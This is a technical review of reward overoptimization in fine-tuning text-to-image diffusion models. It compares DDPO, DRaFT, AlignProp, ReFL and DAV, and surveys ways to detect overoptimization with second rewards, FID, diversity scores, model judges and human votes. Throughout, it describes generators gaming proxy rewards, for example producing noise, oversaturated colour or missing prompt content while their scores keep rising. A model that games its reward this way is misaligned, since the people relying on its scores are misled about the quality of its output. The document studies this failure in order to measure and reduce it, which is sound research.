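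Two other rewards used no learned scorer. The compressibility reward was the negative size of the image in kilobytes when saved as a JPEG, and the incompressibility reward was the positive size. JPEG needs few bytes for smooth areas and many for fine, irregular detail. Training for large files ended in noise, which is close to the best possible result under this reward because random noise has no pattern for JPEG to exploit. The reward measured file size exactly but didn't depend on whether the image showed an animal, so a more accurate scorer would not have prevented the failure.

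Clark and colleagues saw an earlier stage of this failure when they used DRaFT, their reward backpropagation method, with a related JPEG reward. Their overoptimized images had harsh, fine-grained texture, and one octopus had more than eight arms, presumably because extra arms add detail. The Decoder reports that in Black's experiments, training past a certain point destroyed all meaningful content in every task, including prompt matching.

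### Why the images become alike

Clark and colleagues found that training on the aesthetic reward improved images at first, then made them collapse into very similar ones. This is likely with a linear score because moving toward w raises the score of both a wolf and a spider, so what the generator learns from one prompt also raises the reward on the other. Policy-gradient training can add a feedback loop. A look that scores well early fills more of the next batch and is reinforced again, while a look that the model has stopped producing can't be rewarded.

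Clark and colleagues tried to stop the collapse by adding dropout to the predictor. Dropout sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero, so that the generator can't rely on any particular one. The images collapsed even with 95 percent dropout, which may be because the score formula is linear. Dropout normally scales up the surviving values to compensate, here by a factor of 20, so the average score over many random draws is still w · z + b. Dropout therefore makes the gradient noisier without changing which image has the highest average score.

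They also tried a bonus for differences between images in the same batch, comparing each image with only one other to save computation. One version measured the distance between pixel values. Another used LPIPS, which compares the internal features a vision network computes for each image and matches human judgments of similarity better. Neither was satisfactory. A large weight on LPIPS made the batch more varied, but it lowered the aesthetic score and could make the images overly stylized. The bonus is itself a proxy that rewards any visible difference, and exaggerating the style is an easy way to make images differ.

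### Tracking the score beside other measures

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, attribute the collapse partly to the direction of the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes KL(p ‖ q), where p is the model and q the ideal reweighted distribution. This divergence is large when p produces images that are rare under q, but it increases comparatively little when p leaves out whole groups of good images. The reverse, KL(q ‖ p), heavily penalizes such omissions. Their method, DAV, minimizes KL(q ‖ p) by alternating between search and training.

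During the search, the sampler considers several candidates for each next noisy image, four in the main runs. For each candidate it estimates the finished picture and that picture's reward r, then picks one at random with a weight that includes the factor

exp(γᵗ⁻¹ · r / α)

A small α makes the search greedier. The discount γ was 0.9, so at the first of 50 steps the reward counted for only about 0.6 percent (0.9⁴⁹) of its full value. When the reward has a usable gradient, the search also uses it to steer the candidates. Training then makes the chosen paths more probable, and the cycle repeats. A variant, DAV-KL, adds a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

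Lee and colleagues compared these methods with DDPO, DRaFT and TDPO, a reinforcement learning method designed to reduce overoptimization. They used each method to fine-tune Stable Diffusion v1.5 on 40 animal prompts. They used ImageReward to check prompt match and general appeal, and average LPIPS distance to measure diversity.

| Model | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Diversity | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
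| Original | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 | – |
| DDPO, 100 epochs | 6.08 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 18.1 |
| DDPO, 200 epochs | 6.44 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| DDPO, 300 epochs | 6.70 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 54.2 |
| DDPO, 400 epochs | 6.84 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 72.2 |
| DDPO, 500 epochs | 6.82 | −0.44 | 0.44 | 90.3 |
| TDPO | 6.78 | 0.51 | 0.39 | – |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 1.7 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 82.4 |
| DAV-KL | 6.99 | 1.13 | 0.58 | 98.7 |

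The DDPO rows show the usual pattern of overoptimization. The aesthetic score and ImageReward both rose for the first 100 epochs (rounds of sampling and training). ImageReward then fell while the aesthetic score kept rising. Over the last 100 epochs, ImageReward fell another 0.72 points without any gain in the aesthetic score. Diversity declined from the start, so it was an earlier sign of overoptimization than the drop in ImageReward.

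In their main comparison, Lee and colleagues used DDPO and DRaFT checkpoints from just before the collapse, which leaves out both methods' worst results. The fairest comparison is between models with similar aesthetic scores. At aesthetic scores between 6.7 and 7.0, ImageReward was 1.13 for DAV-KL, 0.51 for TDPO, and between −0.44 and 0.67 for DDPO, depending on the length of training. DDPO's results also varied more between runs. At the reported checkpoint, the standard deviation of its ImageReward over three runs was 1.01, compared with 0.04 for DAV-KL. Adding a KL penalty to DDPO helped only modestly, giving an ImageReward of 0.47 at an aesthetic score of 6.93.

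DAV gained 2.6 aesthetic points with no loss of ImageReward, but it lost almost a fifth of the original diversity. More training would probably reduce diversity further, because each search starts from a model that earlier rounds have already shifted toward high rewards. With exact steps and no discount, k rounds would multiply the original probabilities by exp(k · r / α), which eventually leaves only the top-scoring images. Lee and colleagues found that a very small α or too much training per round could reduce ImageReward and diversity.

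On the file-size rewards, DAV-KL scored higher than DDPO in half the computing time. When trained for incompressibility, DAV-KL also preserved more of the animal in sample images, while DDPO often lost it despite earning a lower reward. The increase in proxy reward is therefore a poor guide to the damage, because two methods can reach similar scores with very different pictures.

The methods also differ in how much compute they need. DDPO took 72 GPU hours to reach an aesthetic score of 6.84, while DRaFT, which follows the predictor's gradient, exceeded that score in less than two GPU hours.

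## Backpropagating through the reward model

DRaFT needed little computing time in the aesthetic experiments because it follows the reward's gradient, while DDPO uses only the reward's value. Two other 2023 methods, ReFL and AlignProp, also follow the gradient. The usual worry is that the gradient gives such detailed information about the reward that it also makes the reward's flaws easier to exploit. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026), for instance, states that reward backpropagation makes reward hacking worse.

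### From the score to the weights

AlignProp and DRaFT use a sampler that adds no randomness after the starting noise, so the finished picture is a fixed function of that noise, the prompt and the weights θ. Write zₜ₋₁ = Fₜ(zₜ, θ) for one denoising step on the latent, and x for the picture that the decoder makes from z₀. By the chain rule,

∇r = (∂r/∂x) · (∂x/∂z₀) · Σₜ J₁J₂⋯Jₜ₋₁ · (∂Fₜ/∂θ)

where Jₛ = ∂Fₛ/∂zₛ describes how a small change in the input of step s alters its output. From left to right, the gradient passes from the score to the pixels, through the decoder to the final latent, and back through the denoising steps. The last step (t = 1) contributes directly, while the first of 50 steps contributes only through the 49 that follow it.

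Memory was the obvious obstacle. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), the AlignProp paper, estimated that storing every intermediate value for 50 steps would take about a terabyte per image. Training only LoRA weights halved that. Gradient checkpointing, which stores a few values and recomputes the rest when needed, cut it to 15 gigabytes.

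The long product of matrices is harder to deal with. If each of the 49 matrices stretched the gradient by 20 percent, together they would multiply its length by about 7,600. Clark and colleagues found that gradients did grow sharply as they passed through more steps. In the AlignProp experiments, full backpropagation collapsed within two epochs, and the model then made the same image for every prompt. Clark's team limited the gradient's length, which kept full backpropagation usable, but it still worked much worse than backpropagating through fewer steps. This may be because limiting a gradient's length doesn't change its direction. The gradient through more than 30 steps was almost at right angles to the gradient through the last step alone.

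ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced in the ImageReward paper, avoids the product. They stopped the diffusion model partway through its 40 steps, predicted the clean image directly and scored it with ImageReward. Predictions from the first 15 steps all scored low, but after about 30 steps the scores distinguished good images from bad ones. ReFL therefore stops at a random point in the last ten steps, predicts the clean image, scores it and backpropagates through that one prediction. To slow overfitting, it also keeps training on ordinary captioned images.

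DRaFT-K runs the sampler to the end but backpropagates through only the last K steps. DRaFT-1 uses only the final step, so its gradient involves no product of matrices across steps. It can still change the whole image because every step uses the same weights. DRaFT-LV, a low-variance version, adds a little noise to the finished image, removes it, and sums the reward gradients over several repeats. Two repeats made learning about twice as efficient with roughly 10 percent more computation.

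Clark's team trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 against HPSv2 for 10,000 updates with each method:

| Model | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.2695 |
| DRaFT-50 (full backpropagation) | 0.3033 |
| DRaFT-30 | 0.3116 |
| DRaFT-10 | 0.3431 |
| DRaFT-5 | 0.3500 |
| DRaFT-1 | 0.3467 |
| ReFL | 0.3427 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.3536 |

Five steps did slightly better than one, but DRaFT-1 gives the most reward for the computation. Other teams didn't find that one step was enough. Xu and colleagues report that training on the last step alone was very unstable. In AlignProp, which backpropagates through a random number of steps between 0 and 50, the HPSv2 reward (on a different scale) reached 3.30, against 3.14 with ten steps and 2.91 with one. The training setups differed in many ways, including numerical precision, and no one has isolated the cause of the different results.

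All the scores in the table are proxy rewards, and they are very high. The best ordinary generator in the same comparison scored 0.2786, which is 0.0091 above Stable Diffusion 1.4, while DRaFT-LV's gain over Stable Diffusion 1.4 was about nine times as large. Clark's team describe their models trained on HPSv2 or PickScore alone as overfit, with less diverse and less photographic images.

### What "exploited faster" could mean

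The claim about gradient methods could mean that they reach the same overoptimized state in fewer updates. It could mean that they find flaws in the reward that sampling would miss. Or it could mean that they do more damage for the same gain in reward, or for the same distance from the reference model. The published comparisons hold different things equal:

| Comparison | Held equal | Limitation |
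|---|---|---|
| DRaFT and DDPO, by Clark and colleagues | Reward, prompts | Measures speed, not damage |
| AlignProp and DDPO, by Prabhudesai and colleagues | Reward, base model | AlignProp ends at a much higher reward |
| DRaFT and DDPO, in the DAV experiments | Reward, base model | Checkpoints chosen just before collapse |
| ReFL, DRaFT and DDPO, by Kang and colleagues | Aesthetic score, where the curves overlap | DDPO doesn't reach the highest scores |
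| Gradient methods with and without a flattened reward, by Kim and Sim | Reward, base model | No policy-gradient method |

None of them compares the two kinds of method at equal KL divergence.

### The same failure, sooner

Backpropagating through the reward model raises reward much faster than DDPO does. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT maximized aesthetic scores more than 200 times faster than DDPO. With HPSv2 as the reward, AlignProp took 48 minutes to reach a score that DDPO reached in about 23 hours on the same hardware. A developer who trains with both methods for an afternoon will therefore see overoptimization from the gradient method first.

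There is also a theoretical reason to expect the same destination. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, show that many fine-tuning methods are regressions toward one target. A diffusion model implicitly estimates the score function, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. The ideal fine-tuned model adds a correction to the reference model's estimate:

s*(zₜ) = s_ref(zₜ) + (1/β) · ∇V(zₜ)

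where V(zₜ) = β · log E[exp(r/β) | zₜ] measures the reward still to come from a noisy image, and the average runs over the images that the reference model could make from it. Methods differ mainly in how they estimate ∇V. Backpropagation differentiates the reward, while policy gradients multiply the reward by the random noise that led to it. A result called Stein's identity connects them. For a smooth reward and Gaussian noise ε of width σ,

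E[r(z + σε) · ε] / σ = E[∇r(z + σε)]

The left side needs only reward values, while the right side needs the reward's gradients, but their estimates converge with enough samples. A policy-gradient method can therefore, in principle, follow any reward gradient that backpropagation can. DDPO's results are consistent with this, since they include both the misspelled turtle labels and the images that degraded into noise.

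Gradient-free methods can also deteriorate quickly. Xu and colleagues tested RAFT, which repeatedly fine-tunes a generator on its own highest-scoring images. In human comparisons with the original Stable Diffusion, RAFT's images won 50 percent of the time after one round, 31 percent after two and 21 percent after three. ReFL's images won 59 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues attribute RAFT's decline to overfitting, although repeatedly training a model on its own output can also degrade it for other reasons.

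In practice, gradient methods that rely on a predicted clean image have low variance but a large bias at the noisiest steps, where that prediction is poor. Policy gradients from complete samples are unbiased but have very high variance at the nearly clean steps. Lee and colleagues used this difference to redesign both kinds of method. One redesign reached 0.97 on GenEval using an estimated fifth of the computation of an earlier policy-gradient method. They say the redesigns do not eliminate reward hacking. Their curves of reward against KL divergence compare each redesign only with its own baseline, so they don't show which kind does more harm.

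### Adversarial directions

The two methods may find different flaws in a run of realistic length, even though they agree on average. Stable Diffusion's latent for a 512×512 image contains 16,384 numbers. A random change to all of them has only about 1/128 of its length along any given direction, so a policy gradient needs many samples to detect a narrow flaw, while backpropagation points to it immediately. The CLIP attacks described earlier worked this way, by adding up tiny changes that random noise would almost never line up.

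Examples from few-step generators look like this kind of exploitation. *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation* (2026) used CLIP similarity to words such as "red" and "Picasso" as the reward for a two-step model. DRaFT-1 left the bird in the picture unchanged but added red shadows, cubic shapes and patchy textures. DRaFT-2, which backpropagated through both steps, colored everything red. Coloring everything red is a crude exploit that sampling could presumably find too.

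*Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) also reports artifacts that contributed heavily to the reward. Direct fine-tuning lowered a four-step model's GenEval score from 0.73 to 0.62, while training a separate network to adjust the starting noise, with the generator unchanged, raised it from 0.73 to 0.77. Both methods learn from reward gradients, which suggests that the damage depends on what the gradients are used to change. However, the moment-matching paper reports that the noise method moved further from the original distribution than the paper's own method did at a similar reward.

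Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, offer the most developed version of the adversarial explanation. They suspect that a reward model is least reliable where its score is sharp, meaning that small changes to the image alter it a lot. They measure sharpness as the drop in reward when the image moves a short distance ρ in the worst direction:

S = E[ r(x) − r(x − ρ · ∇r/‖∇r‖) ]

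For small ρ, this is about ρ times the length of the reward's gradient. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT and tracked sharpness and the scores from two other preference models, PickScore and ImageReward, during training. Sharpness correlated with PickScore at −0.80 and with ImageReward at −0.67. These figures are suggestive, but anything that rises steadily during a run will correlate negatively with anything that falls.

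Their remedy, RSA-FT, replaces the reward with its lowest value nearby. It shifts the finished image slightly in the direction that lowers the score fastest, does the same to the generator's weights, and computes the training gradient at the shifted point. A gain that disappears after a tiny change then earns little. The reward model itself needs no retraining. These are the results on the HPSv2 test prompts:

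| Method | HPSv2 (training reward) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.07 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.13 |
| DRaFT-LV with RSA-FT | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.19 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.03 |
| AlignProp with RSA-FT | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.79 |
| ReFL with RSA-FT | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.90 |

RSA-FT improved every score, but without it, only AlignProp's PickScore had fallen below the original model's. Most of these runs were apparently still at a stage of training where a higher training reward goes with better results on other measures. RSA-FT also raised AlignProp's training reward by seven points, so it may simply have helped AlignProp train. In a 17-person study of two larger generators, RSA-FT won 57 to 65 percent of comparisons on appearance and 57 to 68 percent on matching the prompt. Kim and Sim consider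 the study too small to be conclusive.

Sharpness is a plausible cause of some failures of gradient methods, but this experiment can't show that policy gradients avoid it. Testing that would require measuring sharpness in a DDPO run and a DRaFT run at the same HPSv2 score.

### Damage at equal reward

In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test, plotting prompt matching and diversity against the aesthetic score as training progressed. ReFL and DRaFT reached high aesthetic scores, but their prompt matching and diversity dropped sharply. DDPO didn't reach comparable scores, so the plots don't show what its images would have looked like at that level.

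The DAV experiments allow a rough comparison of DRaFT and DDPO at similar aesthetic scores. DRaFT had a higher aesthetic score than DDPO after 400 epochs, and its ImageReward and diversity were only slightly lower. These differences are small compared with DDPO's variation between runs, but they give no sign that DRaFT lost more ImageReward or diversity for a given gain in aesthetic score.

With HPSv2 as the reward, human raters also preferred AlignProp's images to DDPO's, 82 percent of the time for quality and 64 percent for matching the prompt, even though AlignProp had increased the proxy reward much more. At that stage, at least, the extra reward came with better images. That might have changed with longer training, and Prabhudesai and colleagues warn that an imperfect reward can lead to overoptimization.

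Gradient methods also differ a great deal in how they trade off reward and quality. Kang and colleagues' own method, SQDF, uses the reward's gradient at each denoising step but adds a KL penalty and gives less weight to early steps. They report that it achieves higher rewards than their baselines while preserving diversity. In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025), leaving early steps out of training made a gradient method behave more like ReFL, with more oversaturation and artifacts.

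A comparison at equal KL divergence would be harder to make than it sounds. Most methods add up the divergence over the denoising steps, and *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) notes that this sum is only an upper bound on the divergence between the finished images. The reason is that

KL(paths) = KL(final images) + E[KL(paths that end in the same image)]

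and the last term is never negative. Two models with equal path divergence can therefore have moved different distances in the images that users see. With a fully deterministic sampler, the path divergence isn't even a useful number, because any change in a step makes it infinite.

The evidence thus supports the claim about speed. Adversarial directions probably matter in some cases, but greater damage at equal reward remains unproven.

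### Reward gradients during sampling

Developers can also keep the weights fixed and use the reward's gradient to adjust each image during sampling. This is meant to produce the same tilted distribution as in the regularized objective, p ∝ p_ref · exp(λr), with λ = 1/β. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) shows that the usual procedure fails to produce this distribution even when the reward is perfectly smooth.

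Exact guidance follows the gradient of log h, where

h(zₜ) = E[exp(λr(x)) | zₜ]

is an average over all the finished images that could follow from the current noisy one. Nobody can compute this average for a real generator, so programs replace it with a few sampled images, often just one. With one sample, the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves λ∇r. The sampler then pushes toward a higher reward at full strength from the start, as if the final image were already settled.

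A one-dimensional example shows the error. Suppose "images" are numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the reward is −(x − a)² for some target a, and λ = 1. The correct tilted distribution has a variance of 1/3 and a mean two-thirds of the way from 0 to a. One-sample guidance gives a variance of exp(−2), or about 0.14, and a mean 8 percent past the target. The outputs vary too little and their mean shifts too far, although this reward has no adversarial directions. Flattening the reward wouldn't address this error.

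Damping makes λ depend on how much remains undecided. If vₜ is the variance of the finished image given the current noisy one, the damped strength is

λₜ = λ / (1 + 2λvₜ)

In the example, it starts at 1/3, is 1/2 halfway through and reaches 1 at the end. For a single Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, this recovers the tilted distribution exactly. A smaller constant λ can't, because the value that gives the right variance would still put the mean 77 percent of the way to the target instead of 67. Using more samples helps only slowly, because the distance between the k-sample and one-sample results grows at most like √(log k).

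For real images the variance isn't known, so users have to tune it. Dandapanthula and Boffi tried damping on FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter generator. When the reward was the amount of blue minus red and green, ordinary guidance washed out a fox's orange fur, while damped guidance kept the fur orange and turned its sweater and the background blue. With ImageReward as the reward and a prompt for a scene split above and below ground, ordinary guidance produced an image without the split, and damping preserved it. These individual examples illustrate the theory but don't show how often damping helps.

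Damping doesn't help the sampler choose between distinct kinds of image. Suppose half of a generator's outputs are acceptable, half are not, and the reward is constant within each group. The reward's gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so guidance has no effect and half the outputs remain unacceptable. Best-of-n selection works here, because the chance that at least one of n images is acceptable is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, or 94 percent for four images. In a test on FLUX.1-dev, a vision-language judge checked whether a neon sign clearly showed the word "ECLIPSE". Damping raised the reward slightly, while best-of-n raised it substantially.

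## Measuring overoptimization with a second reward or with people

To prove overoptimization, image researchers have to show that the gold reward fell, but they rarely have human judgments for a whole training run. Old ratings don't help because fine-tuning produces images that nobody has rated. New ratings are expensive. If ten people each compare two models on 300 prompts, they make 3,000 judgments, and following one run through ten checkpoints (saved versions of the model) would take 30,000.

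The usual substitute is cross-reward evaluation, which scores a model trained on one reward with a second reward not used in training. Many comparisons in the last two sections used ImageReward or PickScore as the second reward.

### The procedure

Suppose a developer trains a generator on reward A and saves checkpoints at regular intervals. Each checkpoint generates images for the same list of prompts, ideally ones not used in training. Reward A and two rewards not used in training, B and C, then score every image. Plotting B and C against training time shows when they stop rising along with A. Plotting them against A is better for comparing methods, because it compares fast and slow methods at the same value of A.

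The peak of B is the estimate of where overoptimization begins. A slower rise in B than in A isn't a warning sign, since training directly optimizes only A. A long flat stretch in B suggests the model is learning something only A rewards, which may be harmless. If B falls below its starting value, the model has become worse than the original as measured by B.

The second reward should differ in kind from the one used for training. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts common rewards into those for appearance and preference, such as PickScore, and those for prompt matching, such as VQAScore. Training can improve scores in one group while lowering scores in the other. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows an image from a model trained on HPSv3 for 500 steps that scored high on HPSv3 and looked attractive but did badly on explicit criteria covering structure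 and the details of the prompt.

A reward also stops being a fair test once the developer uses it to choose the checkpoint. Picking the checkpoint with the highest B is a small best-of-n selection on B, so B's value there is probably too high, and C can serve as the test instead.

### How much of a gain carries over

Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on PickScore and on HPSv2 in separate runs, then measured both models with HPSv2. They also trained on HPSv2 with prompts from Pick-a-Pic instead of HPSv2's own prompt set, to see how much the prompts mattered.

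| Training reward | HPSv2 score, DRaFT-1 | HPSv2 score, DRaFT-LV |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.2695 | 0.2695 |
| PickScore | 0.2875 | 0.2870 |
| HPSv2, Pick-a-Pic prompts | 0.3332 | 0.3349 |
| HPSv2, its own prompt set | 0.3467 | 0.3536 |

With DRaFT-1, training on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 score by 0.0772, while training on PickScore raised it by 0.0180, or 23 percent as much. Switching to the other prompts reduced the larger gain by only about a sixth, so the choice of reward mattered far more than the choice of prompts. DRaFT-LV, the more efficient optimizer, slightly widened the gap between the HPSv2 and PickScore runs.

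These figures don't prove that HPSv2 training did any damage. Two rewards can favor different images without either being wrong, and Clark's team found that HPSv2 generally encourages more colorful and less photographic images. A model trained on HPSv2 would then score higher on HPSv2 even if people liked both models equally. The PickScore run may also have been weaker overall, since the table doesn't include its PickScore. The gain that did carry over was still about twice the best ordinary generator's lead over the original model.

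A drop in PickScore for the model trained on HPSv2 would be better evidence of damage. Clark's team used PickScore this way, as an approximate measure of overoptimization, when comparing methods for limiting it.

### A second score that falls

Black and colleagues published an early curve in which the second score fell. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on ImageReward with four prompts and tracked the LAION aesthetic score, averaged over 50 images per prompt. For "four wolves in the park", the LAION score began to drop within 25,000 reward queries, or about 100 rounds of sampling and training. They reported no such drop for the other prompts, which asked for a green rabbit, a dog and a cat, and a dog on the moon. They took the drop as the start of significant overoptimization, but considered it neither severe nor unreasonably fast. At 20,000 queries the model could still produce high-quality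 images.

The aesthetic score could also have dropped because the model follows the prompt better. The LAION predictor does not use the prompt, while ImageReward should give higher scores to pictures that show all four wolves, and four wolves may be harder to arrange attractively than one. Comparing only the images that show exactly four wolves, before and after training, would help distinguish this explanation from overoptimization.

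Black's team chose the last good checkpoint by eye for the sample images in their main experiments. Researchers still often identify when a model collapses by looking at its images. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), for example, reports that images collapsed into severe oversaturation at about step 160 of a run in which the HPSv2 score kept rising.

### Statistical measures in place of a second reward

The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, compares a set of generated images with a reference set. A vision network turns each image into a vector of features, and the formula compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the two sets of vectors:

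FID = ‖μ − μ_ref‖² + Tr(Σ + Σ_ref − 2(Σ Σ_ref)^½)

In *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*, Jia, Nan and colleagues (2024) used FID, for which lower is better and the minimum is zero, to monitor two-step image generators. Their method, LaSRO, trains a network to reproduce the rankings of a reward such as ImageReward directly from latents, then uses that network's gradient to fine-tune the generator. They plotted FID against ImageReward after 1,000 to 5,000 updates for LaSRO and three other methods, and describe an inherent trade-off between fidelity and reward. LaSRO had a better combination of the two than the other methods throughout.

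Jia's team reported each method at its checkpoint with the lowest FID. At those checkpoints, LaSRO raised ImageReward from 0.78 to 1.00, while a version of DDPO adapted to few-step generators reached 0.83. Choosing checkpoints this way keeps a method from winning just by training longer, but it makes the comparison only as reliable as FID.

Jia's team warn that FID needs a reference set and doesn't always agree with human judgment. A one-dimensional case shows part of the problem. There, with σ for the standard deviation, the formula reduces to

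FID = (μ − μ_ref)² + (σ − σ_ref)²

FID can give the same score to a generator that has become much more repetitive and to one that has only changed its style, perhaps in a way that users like. For a reference set with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a generator that keeps the mean but halves the standard deviation gets an FID of 0.25, and so does one that keeps the standard deviation but shifts the mean by 0.5.

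Diversity scores that average the distance between pairs of images can stay high even when a generator has collapsed to a few images. If a generator produces only k different pictures, all equally often and all a distance D apart, two random outputs differ with probability 1 − 1/k, so the average distance is (1 − 1/k) · D. With ten pictures, the score is still 90 percent of what a generator that never repeats itself would get.

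### Errors that two rewards share

Cross-reward evaluation works best when the two rewards make different mistakes. Suppose that reward A equals g + s + a and reward B equals g + s + b. Here g is the gold reward, s is an error that both share, and a and b are errors of their own. Treat these as independent bell curves with variances V_g, V_s, V_a and V_b. If someone selects images by A alone, so that A rises by 1 on average, the expected changes in the other two are

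change in B = (V_g + V_s) / (V_g + V_s + V_a)

change in g = V_g / (V_g + V_s + V_a)

With variances of 0.5 for g, 0.3 for s and 0.2 for a, B rises by 0.8 and the gold reward by only 0.5. A researcher relying on B would conclude that 80 percent of the gain was real. Comparing A with B reveals only the error unique to A. If both rewards overrate saturated color, for example, heavy training could keep raising both while the gold reward falls.

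Shared errors are likely in practice. HPSv2 and PickScore are both fine-tuned from the OpenCLIP-H network, and the LAION predictor also uses CLIP vectors. According to *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the datasets behind PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward all consist mostly of lower-quality images, so these models have had little training in distinguishing good modern images from excellent ones.

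### When richer images score lower

Ba's team also found that some metrics wrongly penalize images made from detailed prompts, which could cause false alarms. They had a language model expand short prompts into detailed ones, then generated images from both versions with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. The average CLIP score fell from 0.340 with the short prompts to 0.326 with the detailed ones, and ImageReward fell from 0.955 to 0.914. HPSv2 and PickScore fell by less than half a percent, while the LAION score rose from 6.56 to 6.78.

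Their explanation treats the CLIP score as a ratio of amounts of information:

CLIP score ≈ I(v; t) / √( I(t) · [I(v; t) + I(v | t)] )

I(v; t) is the information the image v shares with the text t, I(t) is all the information in the text, and I(v | t) is what the image adds, such as texture and atmosphere. Added detail increases the denominator, so if the total information in the image doubles while the shared part stays the same, the score drops by 29 percent. The formula is only a rough analogy, because CLIP computes an angle between vectors.

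Ba and colleagues then built two rewards. The first, ICT, measures how fully an image contains what the prompt asks for. Its training labels stop rising once the CLIP score reaches a threshold, so extra detail is not penalized. The second, HP, uses only the image and is trained to rank detailed images first. On test pairs of a detailed image and an ordinary preferred one, PickScore scored the detailed image higher 75 percent of the time and ImageReward 58 percent, while ICT and HP both did so 100 percent of the time. However, Ba's team assumed that the detailed image was better without having people vote on these pairs, and a perfect score may only mean that their models learned to recognize how those images were made.

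That assumption may not hold, because people who type a short prompt sometimes want a simple picture. Generic embellishment was one of the faults in the preference-only runs by Ban and colleagues.

The most useful part of Ba's work here is a full cross-reward table. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo with DRaFT on several rewards in turn, including the product of ICT and HP, and scored each model on all the rewards and on GenEval.

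| Training reward | ImageReward | HPSv2 | PickScore | LAION score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.955 | 0.277 | 22.03 | 6.56 | 0.69 |
| ImageReward | 1.056 | 0.279 | 22.02 | 6.57 | 0.70 |
| HPSv2 | 1.065 | 0.282 | 22.00 | 6.59 | 0.69 |
| PickScore | 1.106 | 0.277 | 22.72 | 6.92 | 0.66 |
| ICT × HP | 1.011 | 0.277 | 22.15 | 6.56 | 0.70 |

The PickScore run scored well on ImageReward and the LAION score, neither of which it was trained on. It even scored higher on ImageReward than the model trained on ImageReward. But its GenEval accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.74 on colors and from 0.55 to 0.48 on giving each object its own color. Ba's team also saw distorted style and color in the images.

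Ten annotators then compared models on 300 prompts, judging both appearance and how well the image expressed the prompt. They preferred the ICT × HP model to the PickScore model 71 percent of the time, although the PickScore model scored higher on three of the four older rewards and level on HPSv2. Someone relying on the automatic scores would therefore have picked the wrong model. But the annotators didn't compare the PickScore model with the original, so their votes don't show whether PickScore training made the generator worse. GenEval, which relies on an object detector, revealed a problem that the preference models did not, which supports choosing a second reward of a different kind.

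### Held-out judges and live votes

A general vision-language model can also compare two images directly. Ban's team had Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 compare fine-tuned models with the originals on 1,000 prompts from Arena users. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first or second image. These are the win rates of models trained on a single preference model (the Ideogram 4 runs also had a text-recognition reward):

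| Generator and preference model | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev, Ban's own preference model | 51% | 42% |
| FLUX.2-dev, PickScore | 46% | 52% |
| Ideogram 4, Ban's own preference model | 27% | 29% |
| Ideogram 4, PickScore | 33% | 40% |

A model as good as the original would win 50 percent of the time. On Ideogram 4, training did clear harm according to both judges. On FLUX.2-dev, the judges disagreed about which run was worse, and the margins of error, about 2.5 points either way, are too small to explain the disagreement. The FLUX.2-dev figures also come from the best of five checkpoints in each run, chosen with Gemini on the same prompts, so they probably understate the damage from training to the end.

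The overall win rates hide a difference between prompt faithfulness and appearance. In Gemini's judgments of the FLUX.2-dev runs, faithfulness to the prompt fell below the original model's level and kept falling as training continued. Appearance stayed at or above the original's level in the run on Ban's own preference model. The single preference score had allowed gains in appearance to offset missing content.

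Ban's team also have live human votes, though only for models trained on a combination of rewards. In blind comparisons on Arena, their final version of FLUX.2-dev gained 69 points over the original on the Elo scale, which converts rating differences into expected win rates:

1 / (1 + 10^(−69/400)) ≈ 0.60

For the same stage of training, the win rate was 63 or 66 percent with Gemini as the judge and 57 or 62 percent with GPT-5.4, depending on the preference model in the mixture. Given the margin of error of 13 or 14 points on each rating, the judges and the voters roughly agree. For Ideogram 4, the rating gain of 19.5 points corresponds to a win rate of 53 percent, and the judges' win rates ranged from 53 to 62 percent. This agreement is encouraging for the use of judges, but it covers only models that had improved. Arena's voters didn't see the preference-only models, and a judge could be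 less accurate on overoptimized images.

Many human studies are much smaller. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) trained on a text-recognition reward and kept GenEval, HPSv3 and another learned reward for testing, which is good practice. Its human check covered only 30 prompts, and a single annotator, one of the paper's authors, judged each pair once. Leaving ties aside, a model only as good as its rival would win at least 20 of 30 comparisons about 5 percent of the time. Even with 300 comparisons, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, which is small enough to detect a collapse but not a slight decline.

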